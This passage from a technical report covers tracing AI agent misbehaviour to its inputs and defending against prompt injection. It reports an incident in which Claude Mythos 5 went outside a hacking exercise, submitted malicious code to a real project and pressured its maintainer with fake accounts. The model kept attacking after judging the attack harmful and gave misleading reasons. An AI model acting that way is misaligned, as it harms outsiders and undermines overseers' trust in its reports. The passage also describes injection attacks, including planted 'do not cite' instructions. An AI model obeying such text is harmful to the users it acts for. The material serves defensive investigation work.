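TracLLM gained an advantage over single-input scoring when Wang and colleagues planted fewer texts. With one planted instruction, TracLLM found 93% of the affected passages, compared with 84% for single-input scoring. With one planted falsehood, it found 92%, compared with 78%.

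The difference was much larger when passages caused the output jointly. In one test, one planted passage stated that Bob's favourite phrase was "No idea", and another instructed the model to answer the question with Bob's favourite phrase. Single-input scoring found 14% of the planted passages, while TracLLM found 95%. When Wang and colleagues repeated the test, TracLLM and AttnTrace each found 98%, but TracLLM took 389 seconds per case and AttnTrace took 21.

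They also split instructions into four parts and scattered the parts through the context. AttnTrace found 77% to 87% of the parts when it returned five texts, and 88% to 98% when it returned ten. Some tools target specific attacks. For example, PromptLocate targets injected instructions, while RAGForensics and RAGOrigin target poisoned databases. The latter two did poorly on split instructions because they score each text separately.

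Running time depends on both the number of calls and the amount of text in each call. Single-input scoring and leave-one-out both need about one call per passage. On MuSiQue, a single-input call contains only one passage and takes less than 0.04 seconds, while a leave-one-out call contains all but one of the passages and takes about 1.7 seconds.

### Asking the model for its sources

Self-citation, where the model cites the texts behind its answer, takes one call, but its accuracy depends heavily on the model. On MuSiQue, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.22 and GPT-4o scored 0.74. On HotpotQA, GPT-4o scored 0.88, higher than TracLLM's 0.80.

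An attacker can easily interfere with this method. When Wang and colleagues added instructions such as "Do not cite this passage" to the planted texts, GPT-4o's precision fell from 0.74 to 0.56 on MuSiQue and from 0.88 to 0.55 on HotpotQA. Amazon's researchers found model citations far more reliable, but their tests included no documents from an attacker. Newer models may cite more accurately and resist such instructions better, but these tests don't measure by how much.

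### How far these results carry over

The tests come from the research group that designed the two leading methods. Most use a small model from 2024, and the outputs are answers to questions. An agent's action usually depends on more kinds of material than an answer does, including the agent's own earlier steps.

Wang and colleagues also tested TracLLM on an agent for health records, planting three malicious entries among the 50 that the agent read from memory. TracLLM found 98% to 100% of the malicious entries across five versions of the attack. This shows that TracLLM can trace an agent's actions, but not that it does so better than a simpler method, because they reported no results for other attribution methods on this agent.

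When Wang and colleagues traced GPT-5's answers through a proxy, AttnTrace found 92% of the passages with injected instructions and 97% of the planted falsehoods. In these tests, too, each planted text alone was enough to produce the wrong answer.

### A3Bench: different questions about the same action

*Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* introduces A3Bench, a set of 1,396 questions about actions in recorded agent runs. The runs come from τ²-bench, where agents handle customer service requests, and AgentDojo, where agents encounter injected instructions. The questions cover which policy an action followed, where a value in it came from, how an earlier failure led to it, or what made the agent act unsafely. Each question has one labelled source among a median of 22 or 23 earlier steps.

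GPT-5.6 proposed the labels and human reviewers checked them. The reviewers saw another plausible source for 17.6% of the questions. The labels describe how information moved through the visible log, so a correct answer does not prove that removing the source would have changed the action.

The researchers tested several attribution methods on 1,041 questions about the actions of GPT-4.1, using three small open models as proxies. The table shows how often each method ranked the labelled source first.

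| Method | Qwen3.5-2B | Granite 3.3-2B | SmolLM3-3B | Passes through the model | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 42% | 38% | 37% | 64 | 10–16 |
| Leave-one-out | 45% | 32% | 34% | 41 | 10–13 |
| Gain as each step is revealed | 26% | 0.1% | 7% | 41 | 6–7 |
| The paper's gradient method | 38% | 57% | 54% | 2 forward, 1 backward | 2–3 |

The gradient method compares the recorded action with an alternative derived from the question and gives more weight to words related to the question. The other methods did not use the question, which accounts for part of the difference. Even without the question, gradients ranked the sources better than any removal method on Granite and SmolLM once the researchers adjusted the scores for the length of each step, but gradients did worse on Qwen.

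Gradients did better on A3Bench than on the planted texts, where their results were near chance, probably because each A3Bench question has a single source. Like leave-one-out, a gradient can miss a text when several copies have the same effect.

The paper's full system combines the three proxies and asks another small model to settle disagreements. It found the source for 64.5% of the questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6, given the log and the question, found 60.4%, GPT-4.1 57.1% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 55.6%. The confidence intervals for the system and Claude overlap, and their strengths differ:

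| Question | Proxy system | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Which policy governed the action? | 85.9% | 54.3% |
| Where did a value come from? | 36.5% | 67.7% |
| How did an earlier failure lead to it? | 41.6% | 22.2% |
| What led to the unsafe action? | 94.8% | 98.8% |

The proxy system did worst on questions about the source of a value, such as where the fraudster's account number came from. In 73% of its errors on such questions, it chose a later step that repeated the value. In one case, a postcode first appeared in an order record at step 12, but the system chose step 17, where the agent reused it. A text search would find the first appearance immediately.

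### Longer runs and steps that hide the cause

*Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,351 runs and labels the main cause of the agent's behaviour in each. The behaviour was an unsafe action in 532 runs, a refusal in 410 and an ordinary action in 409. A language model helped with the labelling, and the researchers acknowledge that some runs have other plausible explanations.

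They tested only leave-one-out and the gain as each step is revealed. On unsafe actions, leave-one-out ranked the labelled cause first in 54.1% of runs, compared with 34.1% for the gain. Leave-one-out's accuracy was 85.2% when the cause came immediately before the action and 36.8% when other steps came between them.

A likely explanation is that the agent's own notes repeat what it read, so removing the original document changes little. The labels for longer attacks support this. Leave-one-out's top three included 64% to 90% of the later steps in which the agent carried out an unsafe action, but only 21% to 29% of the earlier steps that spread the attacker's influence.

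The effect is similar for ordinary actions. In 117 easy cases, the user's request came immediately before the action, and both methods were always right. In the other 292, leave-one-out found the cause 12.0% of the time and the gain found it 46.9% of the time. The cause is usually the user's request, and once the agent has begun the task, its work so far gives plenty of evidence of what the user wanted.

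### AgentTracer: tracing an attack from the log

*AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces injections without rerunning the agent. A language model reads the log and links each tool call to the information that prompted it. The system then checks whether the user's request permits the operation, its target and its conditions. It follows the unauthorised calls back from the suspicious action to the outside material where they began.

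AgentTracer found the exact log line where the malicious content entered in 94.2% of 600 successful attacks. The researchers took the attacks from two sets of agent tasks and mixed their logs with records of 1,800 normal requests, which contained 9,000 tool calls.

On a separate sample of 100 attacks, it scored 94%, while the seven competing systems scored between 40% and 76%. Codex scored 70% when asked to trace the attacks directly. All the systems that needed a language model used the same one, but Yao and colleagues had to rebuild some competitors from their published descriptions.

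AgentTracer depends on the agent's written reasoning to connect the steps. When the researchers linked tool calls only by their order in time, accuracy fell from 91% to 74%. The test also assumes one entry point per attack. In the payment case, both the email and the notice are needed, so a tool that reports one entry point would identify only half of the cause.

None of these three agent benchmarks tests delta debugging or suspiciousness scores on the inputs. The closest comparison uses Who&When, where the A3Bench researchers' gradient method matched FAMAS on the generated logs. On the longer, hand-built logs, the gradient method found 15.5% of the faulty steps, while FAMAS, which could use reruns, found 41.4%. Both methods searched for a faulty step, so the result is weak evidence of which would be better at finding a responsible document.

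### The number of model calls

The next table compares costs for 8 and 200 inputs. The figures for the replay methods assume that two inputs jointly cause the failure and that it happens whenever both are present. "Probabilities" means the model can score text supplied by the investigator.

| Method | Calls for 8 inputs | Calls for 200 inputs | Access needed | Finds joint causes? | Finds redundant causes? |
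|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-citation | 1 | 1 | Text output | If the model cites each part | If the model cites each copy |
| Removing one input at a time, keeping each successful removal | 8–10 | 200 or more | Replay | Yes | One set per search |
| Delta debugging (ddmin) | 16 | About 40–60 | Replay | Yes | One set per search |
| Suspiciousness scores with random inclusion | About 32 | About 50 | Replay | Yes | With more runs |
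| Single-input scoring | 8 | 200 | Probabilities | No | If each is enough alone |
| Leave-one-out | 9 | 201 | Probabilities | Yes | No |
| ContextCite | 64 | 64–500 | Probabilities | Yes | Weakly |
| Shapley, 20 orders | About 140 | About 4,000 | Probabilities | Yes | Yes, with lower scores |
| TracLLM with Shapley | 28 | About 1,160 | Probabilities | Yes | Usually, if it returns enough texts |
| Gradient | 1, plus a backward pass | 1, plus a backward pass | Gradients | Sometimes | Often not |
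| Average attention | 1 | 1 | Attention weights | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| AttnTrace | 30 | 30 | Attention weights | Yes, in tests | Yes, in tests |

TracLLM's figures apply when it returns two texts from 8 inputs and five from 200. Methods that need probabilities, gradients or attention weights can also run on a proxy model.

The amount of work per call can also vary widely. Scoring a recorded action takes less work than replaying a decision, and rerunning a whole task, as FAMAS does, takes far more than either.

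Replay methods need more runs when failures are irregular. The following table covers the payment agent's eight inputs, where the email and the notice together cause the failure. The delta debugging figures include enough repeats to give each failing set a 99% chance of showing the failure. The random inclusion figures are the runs needed to collect eight failures.

| Failure rate when both inputs are present | Delta debugging | Random inclusion |
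|---|---|---|
| 100% | 16 | 32 |
| 80% | 41 | 40 |
| 60% | 67 | 53 |
| 30% | 169 | 107 |
| 10% | 568 | 320 |

The two methods need about the same number of replays at a failure rate of 80%, and random inclusion needs fewer at lower rates. These figures assume that the agent makes the wrong transfer only when both inputs are present. Methods that read the model's probabilities avoid most of these replays.

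### Choosing a method

The following procedure starts with the cheapest checks.

1. **Search the log for distinctive details of the action.** If the agent used an unfamiliar account number, email address or web link, a text search finds every input that contains it. This costs no model calls and also finds exact copies. It can't find an input that persuaded the agent to use the detail, such as the payment agent's email. Group exact copies into one unit before running any other test, so that they are removed together.

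2. **Replay the unchanged decision about ten times.** If the failure occurs every time, a deletion search is a good choice. If it occurs in fewer than about eight replays, use random inclusion or the model's probabilities. If it never occurs, check whether the agent had already committed itself at an earlier step, or whether the replay is missing part of the original state.

3. **Check what access the model allows.** If it provides probabilities, run both single-input scoring and leave-one-out, because each can find causes that the other misses. If the model returns only text, use replays for the main search. A proxy can suggest where to look first.

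4. **Count the inputs.** With fewer than about 30 and a reliable failure, remove one at a time and keep each removal after which the failure persists. With more, use delta debugging. If there are hundreds of long inputs, AttnTrace can first produce a shortlist. Make it longer than the expected number of causes, then replay the real agent with only the shortlist and the material the task needs. If the failure persists, search within the shortlist. If it stops, the shortlist may lack part of a joint cause and should be extended.

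5. **Allow for the likely kind of cause.** For repeated injections that each give a complete instruction, single-input scoring is fast and accurate. If one document only makes sense with another, use leave-one-out or delta debugging. If an attacker may have planted several differently worded versions, use AttnTrace or TracLLM, or repeat the deletion search after removing one member of the set it found.

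Suppose the payment agent runs on a hosted model that returns only text. In the original case, the text search finds the notice, and removing inputs one at a time identifies both the notice and the email in 8 to 10 replays. In the noisy version, random inclusion would replace these removals. In the copy variant, the text search finds both notices before any model calls. If the two notices are grouped as one unit, removing either that unit or the email stops the wrong transfer, so even leave-one-out finds the complete cause.

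## Confirming that the input found is the cause

Each method so far identifies one or more inputs as the cause of the misbehaviour, but the result may be wrong. A chance result may have misdirected the search, a proxy model may have reacted differently from the agent's own model, or the method may be unable to detect the kind of cause involved. Four experiments can test whether the identified inputs are the cause: removing them, adding them to a run that went well, replacing them with harmless text, and repeating the incident on a related task.

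These experiments need new replays. A search compares many sets of inputs and reports the one with the most evidence against it, so luck has probably inflated that evidence. The investigator should also fix the number of replays in advance, because stopping as soon as the difference looks convincing too often means stopping at a difference caused by chance.

### How many replays each check needs

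Every check compares the failure rates of two versions of the context. Suppose the payment agent makes the wrong transfer in 60% of runs with the email and the notice, and in 10% of runs without them. In the earlier calculation, the investigator needed only 10 replays to tell these rates apart because the 10% was assumed to be known. When confirming a cause, the investigator usually has to measure both rates.

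*Fisher's exact test* gives the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if both versions really had the same failure rate. By convention, a probability below 5% counts as evidence of a real difference.

| Replays of each version | Expected wrong transfers | Chance that the test detects the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 and 1 | 47% |
| 15 | 9 and 1.5 | 74% |
| 20 | 12 and 2 | 91% |

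Twenty replays of each version are a reasonable default. If the wrong transfer happens every time with the inputs and never without them, four of each are enough.

The next table applies this default to the noisy version of the payment case, where the transfer happens in 60% of runs that include both documents and in no other runs. A "clean run" is a recorded payment that went to the right account.

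| Check | Versions compared, 20 replays each | Expected wrong transfers | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove | Full context; context without the email and the notice | 12 and 0 | The rate falls to the background level |
| Add | Clean run; clean run with the email and the notice | 0 and 12 | The rate rises to about that of the incident |
| Replace | Harmless text in place of the email and the notice; harmless text in place of the minutes and the exchange rates | 0 and 12 | Only the first replacement stops the transfers |
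| Related task | Three new tasks, each without and with an equivalent pair of documents | 0 and 12 on each task | The transfers recur on at least two of the three tasks |

The whole sequence takes 240 replays. It doesn't show intent: a genuine notice of new bank details would pass every check too.

### Removing the inputs and adding them to a clean run

Removing the named inputs tests whether the misbehaviour depends on them, and adding them tests whether they are enough to produce it. A wrong answer can pass one check and fail the other. The table shows what would happen in the original case, where the transfer is certain when both documents are present, and in the variant with a second copy of the notice.

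| Case and named inputs | Wrong transfer after removing them all? | Wrong transfer after adding them to a clean run? | Error in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: email, notice | No | Yes | None |
| Original: notice | No | No | Omits the email |
| Original: email, policy, notice | No | Yes | Includes the policy unnecessarily |
| Original: exchange rates | Yes | No | Names an irrelevant input |
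| Copy: email, first notice | No | Yes | Omits the second notice |

An investigator who identified only the notice as the cause would see the transfers stop after removing it and might end the investigation there. But when the notice is added to a clean run, the agent still pays the right account, which shows that the notice alone isn't enough to cause the misbehavior.

Three of the five answers pass both checks, but two of those three are flawed. Removing each named input by itself from the full context shows the flaws. The transfer still happens without the policy in the original case, and without the first notice in the copy variant. To learn why, the investigator can add the remaining named inputs to the clean run. In the original case, the email and the notice still cause the transfer, so the policy is unnecessary. In the copy variant, the email alone does not cause it, so the first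 notice is needed there, and the full context must contain a substitute for it.

A good choice for the clean run is September's payment to the same supplier, with the same instructions and tools. It must contain nothing about a change of bank, or an added email could combine with a notice that was already there. Each added document should come with the tool call that fetched it, so that the history still makes sense. Before adding anything, the investigator should replay the clean run unchanged to check that the agent still pays correctly.

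If the two documents redirect 60% of payments in the incident but only 20% in the clean run, some other part of the incident makes the agent more likely to accept them. The investigator can look for it by moving the remaining inputs into the clean run a few at a time. If the agent makes 20 correct payments out of 20 after the documents are removed, that rules out failure rates above about 14% with 95% confidence, but this limit may not be low enough for an agent that makes thousands of payments.

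### Replacing the inputs with harmless text

Replacing an input with other text of the same length guards against the side effects of deletion described earlier, such as a shorter context. Suppose the exchange rates fill ten pages, and in a context that long the agent tends to overlook the company's rule that staff must confirm new bank details by telephone. Without the exchange rates, the agent notices the rule, and wrong transfers fall from 60% to 10%. An investigator relying on removal alone would blame the content of the exchange rates. If replacing them with ten pages of different figures brings wrong transfers back to 60%, their length caused the errors, not their content.

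The email could be replaced with a message of the same length from the same sender about new office hours, and the notice with a letter on the same letterhead announcing a new delivery address. Replacing both together avoids leaving an email that refers to a notice no longer in the files.

Replacing the minutes and the exchange rates in the same way tests whether the replacement text itself affects the failure rate, which should stay the same. Another test is to keep the email and the notice but swap their positions with those of other documents. If the failure rate drops sharply, their position contributed to the incident as well as their content.

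### Repeating the test on related tasks

An input can cause one incident without being dangerous elsewhere. Testing the agent on related tasks shows whether it has a general weakness. For the payment agent, each task should keep the structure of the fraud, in which a message says that a second document replaces the details on file, and change everything else. One task might involve a different supplier, another a refund to a customer, and a third an employee's salary account.

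*ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) automates this kind of test. The system builds executable tasks from 14 examples in 10 benchmarks. When an agent fails a task, a language model reads the log and suggests what the error was, where it occurred, what triggered it and how to correct it. ProbeAgent then builds new tasks that keep the trigger but change the subject, the data or the file format. For instance, an agent that analysed a spreadsheet but never saved its report might next have to query a database and save the result. A language model judges whether the same error recurs.

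An explanation passes if the system has tested at least three related tasks and the error recurs in at least two thirds of them. Huang and colleagues ran 22 agent configurations, each a combination of a model and the program that runs it, and collected 1,244 explained failures. They report the results of related tasks for a set of 239 explanations, of which 119 reached testing within the budget:

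| Result | Explanations |
|---|---|
| The error recurred in at least two thirds of the related tasks | 20 |
| It recurred in some tasks, but fewer than two thirds | 26 |
| It recurred in none | 48 |
| The system tested fewer than three tasks | 25 |

Of the 94 explanations with enough tests, only 21% passed, and 51% described an error that never recurred. A convincing explanation of one log is therefore a poor predictor of what an agent will do on the next task. But an explanation that fails this check may still be right about the original incident. Huang and colleagues classify errors that never recur as task-specific and don't treat the explanations of those errors as disproved.

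The rule also gives rare errors a fair chance of passing. ProbeAgent runs each task three times and counts the error as recurring if it appears in any run. With three related tasks, an error that occurs in 60% of runs would pass 99% of the time. An error that occurs in 10% of runs would pass 18% of the time and would not appear in any of the tasks 39% of the time.

All the related tasks contain the suspected trigger, so an agent that makes the same error with or without it would pass too. The payment check therefore runs each new task with and without the two documents. Human reviewers accepted 90% of the descriptions that ProbeAgent assigned to failures, which shows that the descriptions fit the errors but not that the triggers caused them.

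New tasks can also be faulty. Over 1,451 rounds of building tasks, automatic checks rejected 349 candidates, and a language model reviewing the rest rejected another 638. The most common fault was a shortcut that earned credit without the intended work. A related payment task could also be faulty if the payment tool lacked the correct account, because the agent would be unable to choose it.

### When no document is to blame

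If the agent still misbehaves after the investigator has removed every document, the cause may be the developer's standing instructions, how the task was set up, or the model's *dispositions* (its tendencies to act in certain ways across many contexts).

These causes can also be missed when a document passes the checks. Suppose the developer has told the payment agent to use the newest bank details in the company's files, so the notice redirects the payment without any email. Removing the notice stops the transfer, and adding it to a clean run with the same instruction causes one. Both the notice and the instruction are causes, and correcting the instruction would also protect the company from the next false notice. Or suppose someone had deleted the supplier's account from the payment tool, so the agent could finish the task only by following the notice. Restoring the account would show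 how much the set-up contributed.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, investigated an incident of this kind. In July 2026 it gave Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, a hacking exercise that required retrieving protected data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and the usual cyber safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that this did no real-world harm.

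During the attack, the model described the maintainer as a simulated character. One possible cause was therefore missing or misleading information about the target, in which case correcting it should have stopped the attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this in a simulation without internet access:

1. They condensed the recorded run into a summary just before the model submitted the malicious code. The original exercise had used the same procedure to keep the history short.
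2. They added between 0 and 16 edits. These stated or implied that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise, and that the model was on the live internet.
3. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns and checked whether it harmed the maintainer, tried to, or prepared to. They ran 25 replays at each of nine levels of editing, a total of 225 per model.
4. Separately, they asked the model whether an attack would harm a real person and whether it was within the rules.

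The attack rate did not fall with all 16 edits in place. Mythos 5 continued the attack in 25 of 25 replays, which puts the true rate above 88% with 95% confidence. About four edits were enough to make it say, more often than not, that the attack was harmful and out of scope, but it still attacked when it resumed the task. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack the maintainer, it continued the attack in 3 of 25 replays.

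The model therefore responded far more to an explicit prohibition than to facts that implied one. A deletion search could not have found that the missing instruction mattered, because it only removes text already in the context. The investigator has to add the instruction and see whether the behaviour changes. Cyber Daily quotes AISI as saying that it had been unclear whether models with alignment training needed such instructions.

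The replays also show why it is risky to accept a model's own account of which inputs mattered. In 90% of its answers about whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was simulated, though many human programmers keep such a file. Some of the 16 edits removed other details that the model had cited as signs of simulation, and it attacked anyway, so its stated reasons were not what kept the attack going. As the attack went on, Mythos 5 said more and more often that the maintainer was simulated, although a language model that reviewed the tool results found evidence for a link to the exercise in only 1 of 25 runs. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning.

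The best way to test a model's dispositions is to give other models the same context. In these replays, Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked, while most of the others often did. The researchers then built a much larger set of related tasks, consisting of 100 simulated hacking exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. Four other models did so in 1% or less.

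Such differences suggest that the behaviour depends on the model, but a low rate can have several explanations. When GPT-5.5 didn't attack, its reasoning mostly mentioned practical obstacles, so it might attack where the obstacles were smaller. The newer Anthropic models often recognised the exercise as a test of their conduct, while Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement came from better training. GPT-6 Astra's rate is also uncertain, because it stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated.

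The incident replays also started after the model had planned the attack. The summary still contained that plan, and the edits added new facts around it without deleting it. The results therefore show what failed to stop an attack already under way, but not what started it. Replays without the plan, or from before the model chose its target, would help separate the plan's influence from the model's general tendencies.

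The set-up contributed too, though the replays don't measure by how much. Cyber Daily reports that AISI had misconfigured the exercise so that it had no apparent solution, which AISI believes pushed the models towards more extreme methods. Replaying the exercise with a working solution would test that explanation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other incidents in which Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, when a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. To test whether the false statement was the cause, the investigator would correct it and replay the run.

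### Influence carried through memory

An input can affect an agent long after its text has left the context. Suppose the payment agent reads the fraudulent notice in September while preparing a list of suppliers, and saves "Supplier has changed banks, use the new account" to its memory, along with the account number. Someone later deletes the notice. In October the program loads the saved text into a new session, and the agent pays the fraudster without opening the email or the notice.

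All the methods in this report would correctly identify the memory entry as the cause of the October payment. But the agent wrote that entry itself, so an investigator who looks no further may conclude that the agent made the number up. Deleting the entry stops the wrong transfers only until the agent reads another copy of the notice. If the notice is still in the files, it and the entry are redundant causes, and removing only the notice does not change the agent's behavior.

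Summaries can have the same effect within a single task. In the AISI incident, the program condensed the history whenever it grew too long, and the summary used the word "personas" for real people. The model then worked from that label without the material that had led to it. Järviniemi and colleagues replaced such wording with neutral terms before all their replays. The model still continued the attack, so it did not need the label to do so, but the label may have helped to start the attack.

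A log that holds the exact context of every model call, as recommended earlier, already shows what the agent read before it wrote a memory entry or summary. To trace this kind of influence, the investigator also needs three things:

- **Every write.** The log should hold the exact text of each memory entry or summary, with the session and step that produced it and any version it replaced.
- **Every read.** When a program loads an entry into a later context, the log should record the entry's identifier and version.
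- **Old sessions.** The company has to keep the log of a session for as long as any memory entry from it remains in use. If it deletes logs after 30 days but keeps memories for a year, it will lose the origin of most of them.

With these records, the investigator can trace the October payment to the memory entry, and the entry to the September step that wrote it. The investigator can then treat writing the fraudster's number to memory as the harmful action, and replay the September session with different documents removed to find which one led to it. If the entry was based on an older entry, the investigator can repeat the procedure.

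Confirming each link separately takes less work than testing the whole chain at once. Suppose the notice leads to the false entry in 50% of September replays, the entry leads to the wrong transfer in 60% of October replays, and neither effect occurs without its cause. For each link, 15 replays with the cause and 15 without it have at least a 94% chance of confirming the link. Across both sessions, the notice leads to a wrong transfer only 30% of the time. A single experiment needs about 30 replays of both sessions with the notice and 30 without it to have a 92% chance of confirming that effect.

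To repair the agent, the company needs to delete the notice, delete or regenerate every memory entry and summary that the agent produced after reading it, and then replay the October payment to check that the agent uses the account on file.

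## Checking an action before it runs

Removal tests can also check a tool call that the agent has proposed but not yet made. The check looks for the part of the context that led to the call, and it stops or repairs the call if that part seems to be a document rather than the user's request.

A check that runs before an action has to finish in seconds, while an investigator can run 240 replays of one incident. Most of the calls it checks are harmless, so false alarms matter more than in an investigation. If the check wrongly stops 5% of harmless calls, a task with 20 harmless calls has a 64% chance of being interrupted at least once.

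A high influence score means little by itself because every action depends on something in the context. The four defences in this section rely on the assumption that an action depends mainly on the user's request in normal work, but mainly on a document during an attack.

### CausalArmor: weighing the request against each tool output

CausalArmor acts only when the agent proposes a *privileged* action, such as sending a message, writing a file or running a program. Searches and reads go ahead unchecked. For a privileged action, the system takes these steps:

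1. It measures how far the log-probability of the proposed call falls without the user's request, and how far it falls without each tool output. This is leave-one-out, with each result divided by the number of tokens in the call.
2. It flags every tool output that outweighs the request.
3. A language model cleans the flagged outputs. It sees the user's request and the proposed tool, and its task is to remove instructions and keep relevant facts.
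4. The system replaces everything the agent wrote after the first flagged output with a placeholder.
5. The agent chooses its action again from the cleaned context.

If $\bar{\Delta}_U$ is the score of the user's request and $\bar{\Delta}_S$ the score of a tool output, the rule in step 2 is to flag the output when

$$\bar{\Delta}_S > \bar{\Delta}_U - \tau.$$

The margin $\tau$ is zero by default, so the system flags an output only if it scores higher than the user's request. A larger margin flags more outputs, and a large enough one makes the system clean every output. A low score for the request alone does not raise an alarm, because a confused agent can also lose track of what the user wanted.

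Suppose the payment agent is about to send €4,800 to the fraudster, in a call of 20 tokens. Without the user's request, the probability of this exact call falls from nearly 100% to 1%, a drop of 4.6 in log-probability. Without the email, it falls to 0.1%, a drop of 6.9. Without the notice, the model would have to guess a ten-digit account number, so the log-probability drops by about 23. Dividing each drop by the 20 tokens gives scores of 0.23 for the request, 0.35 for the email and 1.15 for the notice. CausalArmor flags the email and the notice because both score higher than the request.

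Cleaning them may not stop the fraud, however, because the account number looks like a relevant fact that the cleaning model should keep. If the model keeps the number, the agent may choose the same transfer again.

### How well CausalArmor works

The hardest test of CausalArmor used DoomArena, a benchmark in which a second language model plays the attacker. In its 115 online shop tasks, the attacker reads the conversation between the customer and the agent, then rewrites the product catalogue to fit what was said. The agent ran on Gemini 3 Pro.

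| Defence | Attack success rate | Harmless tasks completed | Time on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 73.6% | 1.00 |
| Repeating the user's request | 72.7% | 65.0% | 1.06 |
| PiGuard, a trained detector | 5.6% | 55.1% | 1.16 |
| CausalArmor | 3.7% | 71.0% | 1.38 |

PiGuard stopped nearly as many attacks, but it kept the agent from finishing a quarter of the harmless tasks it could otherwise complete. CausalArmor blocked far fewer of them, although harmless tasks took 1.38 times as long.

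On AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests agents against injected instructions, CausalArmor held attack success below 1% for three models and three styles of attack. Its effect on harmless tasks varied by model, though *CausalArmor* describes it as small. Gemini 3 Pro completed 92.8% of these tasks without the defence and 86.6% with it, and Claude 4 Sonnet's rate fell from 89.4% to 82.5%. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved slightly.

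Masking the agent's earlier reasoning lowered the attack success rate from 1.75% to 0.29%, averaged over all models and attacks. In one case, a user asked the agent to read a landlord's notice and follow it. The notice announced a rent increase, and an attacker had added a false claim that the agent must first send a payment to unlock the full text. Cleaning removed the claim, but the agent had already written that it needed to make the payment, and it went on to do so. With that reasoning masked, the agent turned to the rent increase instead.

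The paper also derives an upper limit on the chance that an attack succeeds:

$$\Pr(\text{success}) \le T \cdot M \cdot e^{-(\beta+\gamma)}.$$

Here $T$ is the number of steps and $M$ is the number of possible malicious actions. $\beta$ is how strongly the model prefers the right action without the cleaned text, measured in log-probability, and $\gamma$ is how much the cleaned text adds to that preference. With 20 steps, 10 malicious actions and $\beta + \gamma = 10$, the limit is 0.9%. With $\beta + \gamma = 5$, it exceeds 100% and so guarantees nothing. The proof also assumes that cleaning works, and it doesn't cover attacks that the system fails to flag.

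### Using a smaller model for the scores

To work with closed models, CausalArmor calculates the probabilities on an open proxy model, by default Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters. The proxy scores all the shortened contexts in one batch. In their conference slides, *Causal Armor*, Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026) put the added time at about 10% of one call to the agent's own model.

The researchers tried proxies of several sizes from the Gemma, Qwen and Ministral families, with Gemini 3 Pro as the agent. Proxies with more than 8 billion parameters caught most attacks, and those with more than 12 billion stopped nearly all. Gemma models gave the best balance of speed and security, possibly because Google makes both Gemma and Gemini.

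These tests show that a proxy can give a warning at the right time. They don't show whether its scores match those of the agent's model, which nobody outside Google can calculate. Kim and colleagues call this an open question. A live check can tolerate some mismatch because it only has to decide whether a document has more influence than the request. An investigator who wants to rank eight documents needs more accurate scores.

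### Why leave-one-out works here

Leave-one-out did badly in the comparison of ten methods because each case contained five interchangeable planted texts. It works well in CausalArmor because one tool output in the agent benchmarks usually contains the whole instruction, so removing that output removes the support for the harmful call. CausalArmor also removes whole tool outputs, so a single removal deletes an instruction even if it appears twice on one web page.

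*CausalArmor* calls this pattern a *causal bottleneck*. An attacker may set up an attack over several steps, but one passage usually has to turn that setup into a specific action, and that passage gets a high score. The high score was enough for the system to detect the multi-step attacks in AgentDojo.

The bottleneck appeared regularly in these tests, but it isn't guaranteed to appear elsewhere. When several inputs share influence over an action, each one's score falls, and all of them may stay below the threshold. The paper acknowledges this and suggests scoring groups of inputs together, for instance with approximate Shapley values, which would take more computation.

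### AttriGuard: the same decision with weaker instructions

Removing a document also removes facts that the agent may need. AttriGuard, the defence by He and colleagues, instead rewrites tool outputs to keep the facts and weaken the instructions. Before a tool call runs, it replays the agent's decision with the rewritten outputs and the same past actions. If the agent still proposes an equivalent call, the original call runs. If not, AttriGuard blocks the call, on the assumption that instructions in the tool outputs caused it.

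A language model can rewrite each tool output in three ways:

- **Structure.** It turns data that looks like a command into prose. A record with an amount of 100 and a recipient X becomes a sentence giving the amount and the recipient.
- **Perspective.** It turns direct address into a report. "You should send the report" becomes a statement that the text says someone should send the report.
- **Justification.** It weakens claims of necessity. A sentence saying that the task requires a payment becomes a sentence saying that, according to the text, the payment is relevant to the task.

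The default setting uses the first two. In tests with GPT-4.1-mini, using only the first let 12.2% of attacks through, and adding the third gave no further protection against fixed attacks.

The comparison between the two calls has to allow harmless differences, such as a reworded email. AttriGuard first looks for a call to the same tool. If it finds one with the same arguments, apart from formatting, the original call passes. If only the arguments differ, a language model judges whether the original call still fits the user's request. Requiring identical arguments also stopped every attack, but the agent completed 64.7% of harmless tasks instead of 70.6%.

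AttriGuard uses the rewritten outputs only for the check, and the agent keeps working from the originals. In a test where the agent worked from the rewritten text instead, it completed only 61.8% of harmless tasks, because rewriting can lose details that a tool call needs.

On AgentDojo, with four models and four styles of fixed attack, the attack success rate against AttriGuard was 0%. It was also 0% against CaMeL, a defence that plans the whole task before the agent reads any outside text. But with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the agent completed 67.4% of harmless tasks under AttriGuard and only 38.0% under CaMeL. An agent with AttriGuard used about twice as many tokens and took about three times as long as an unprotected one.

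Long tasks are harder for AttriGuard because every call must pass the check. On travel bookings, which can need 18 calls, a Llama 3.3 agent completed about 20% fewer harmless tasks with the defence than without it. He et al. suggest asking the user to confirm a suspicious call instead of blocking it.

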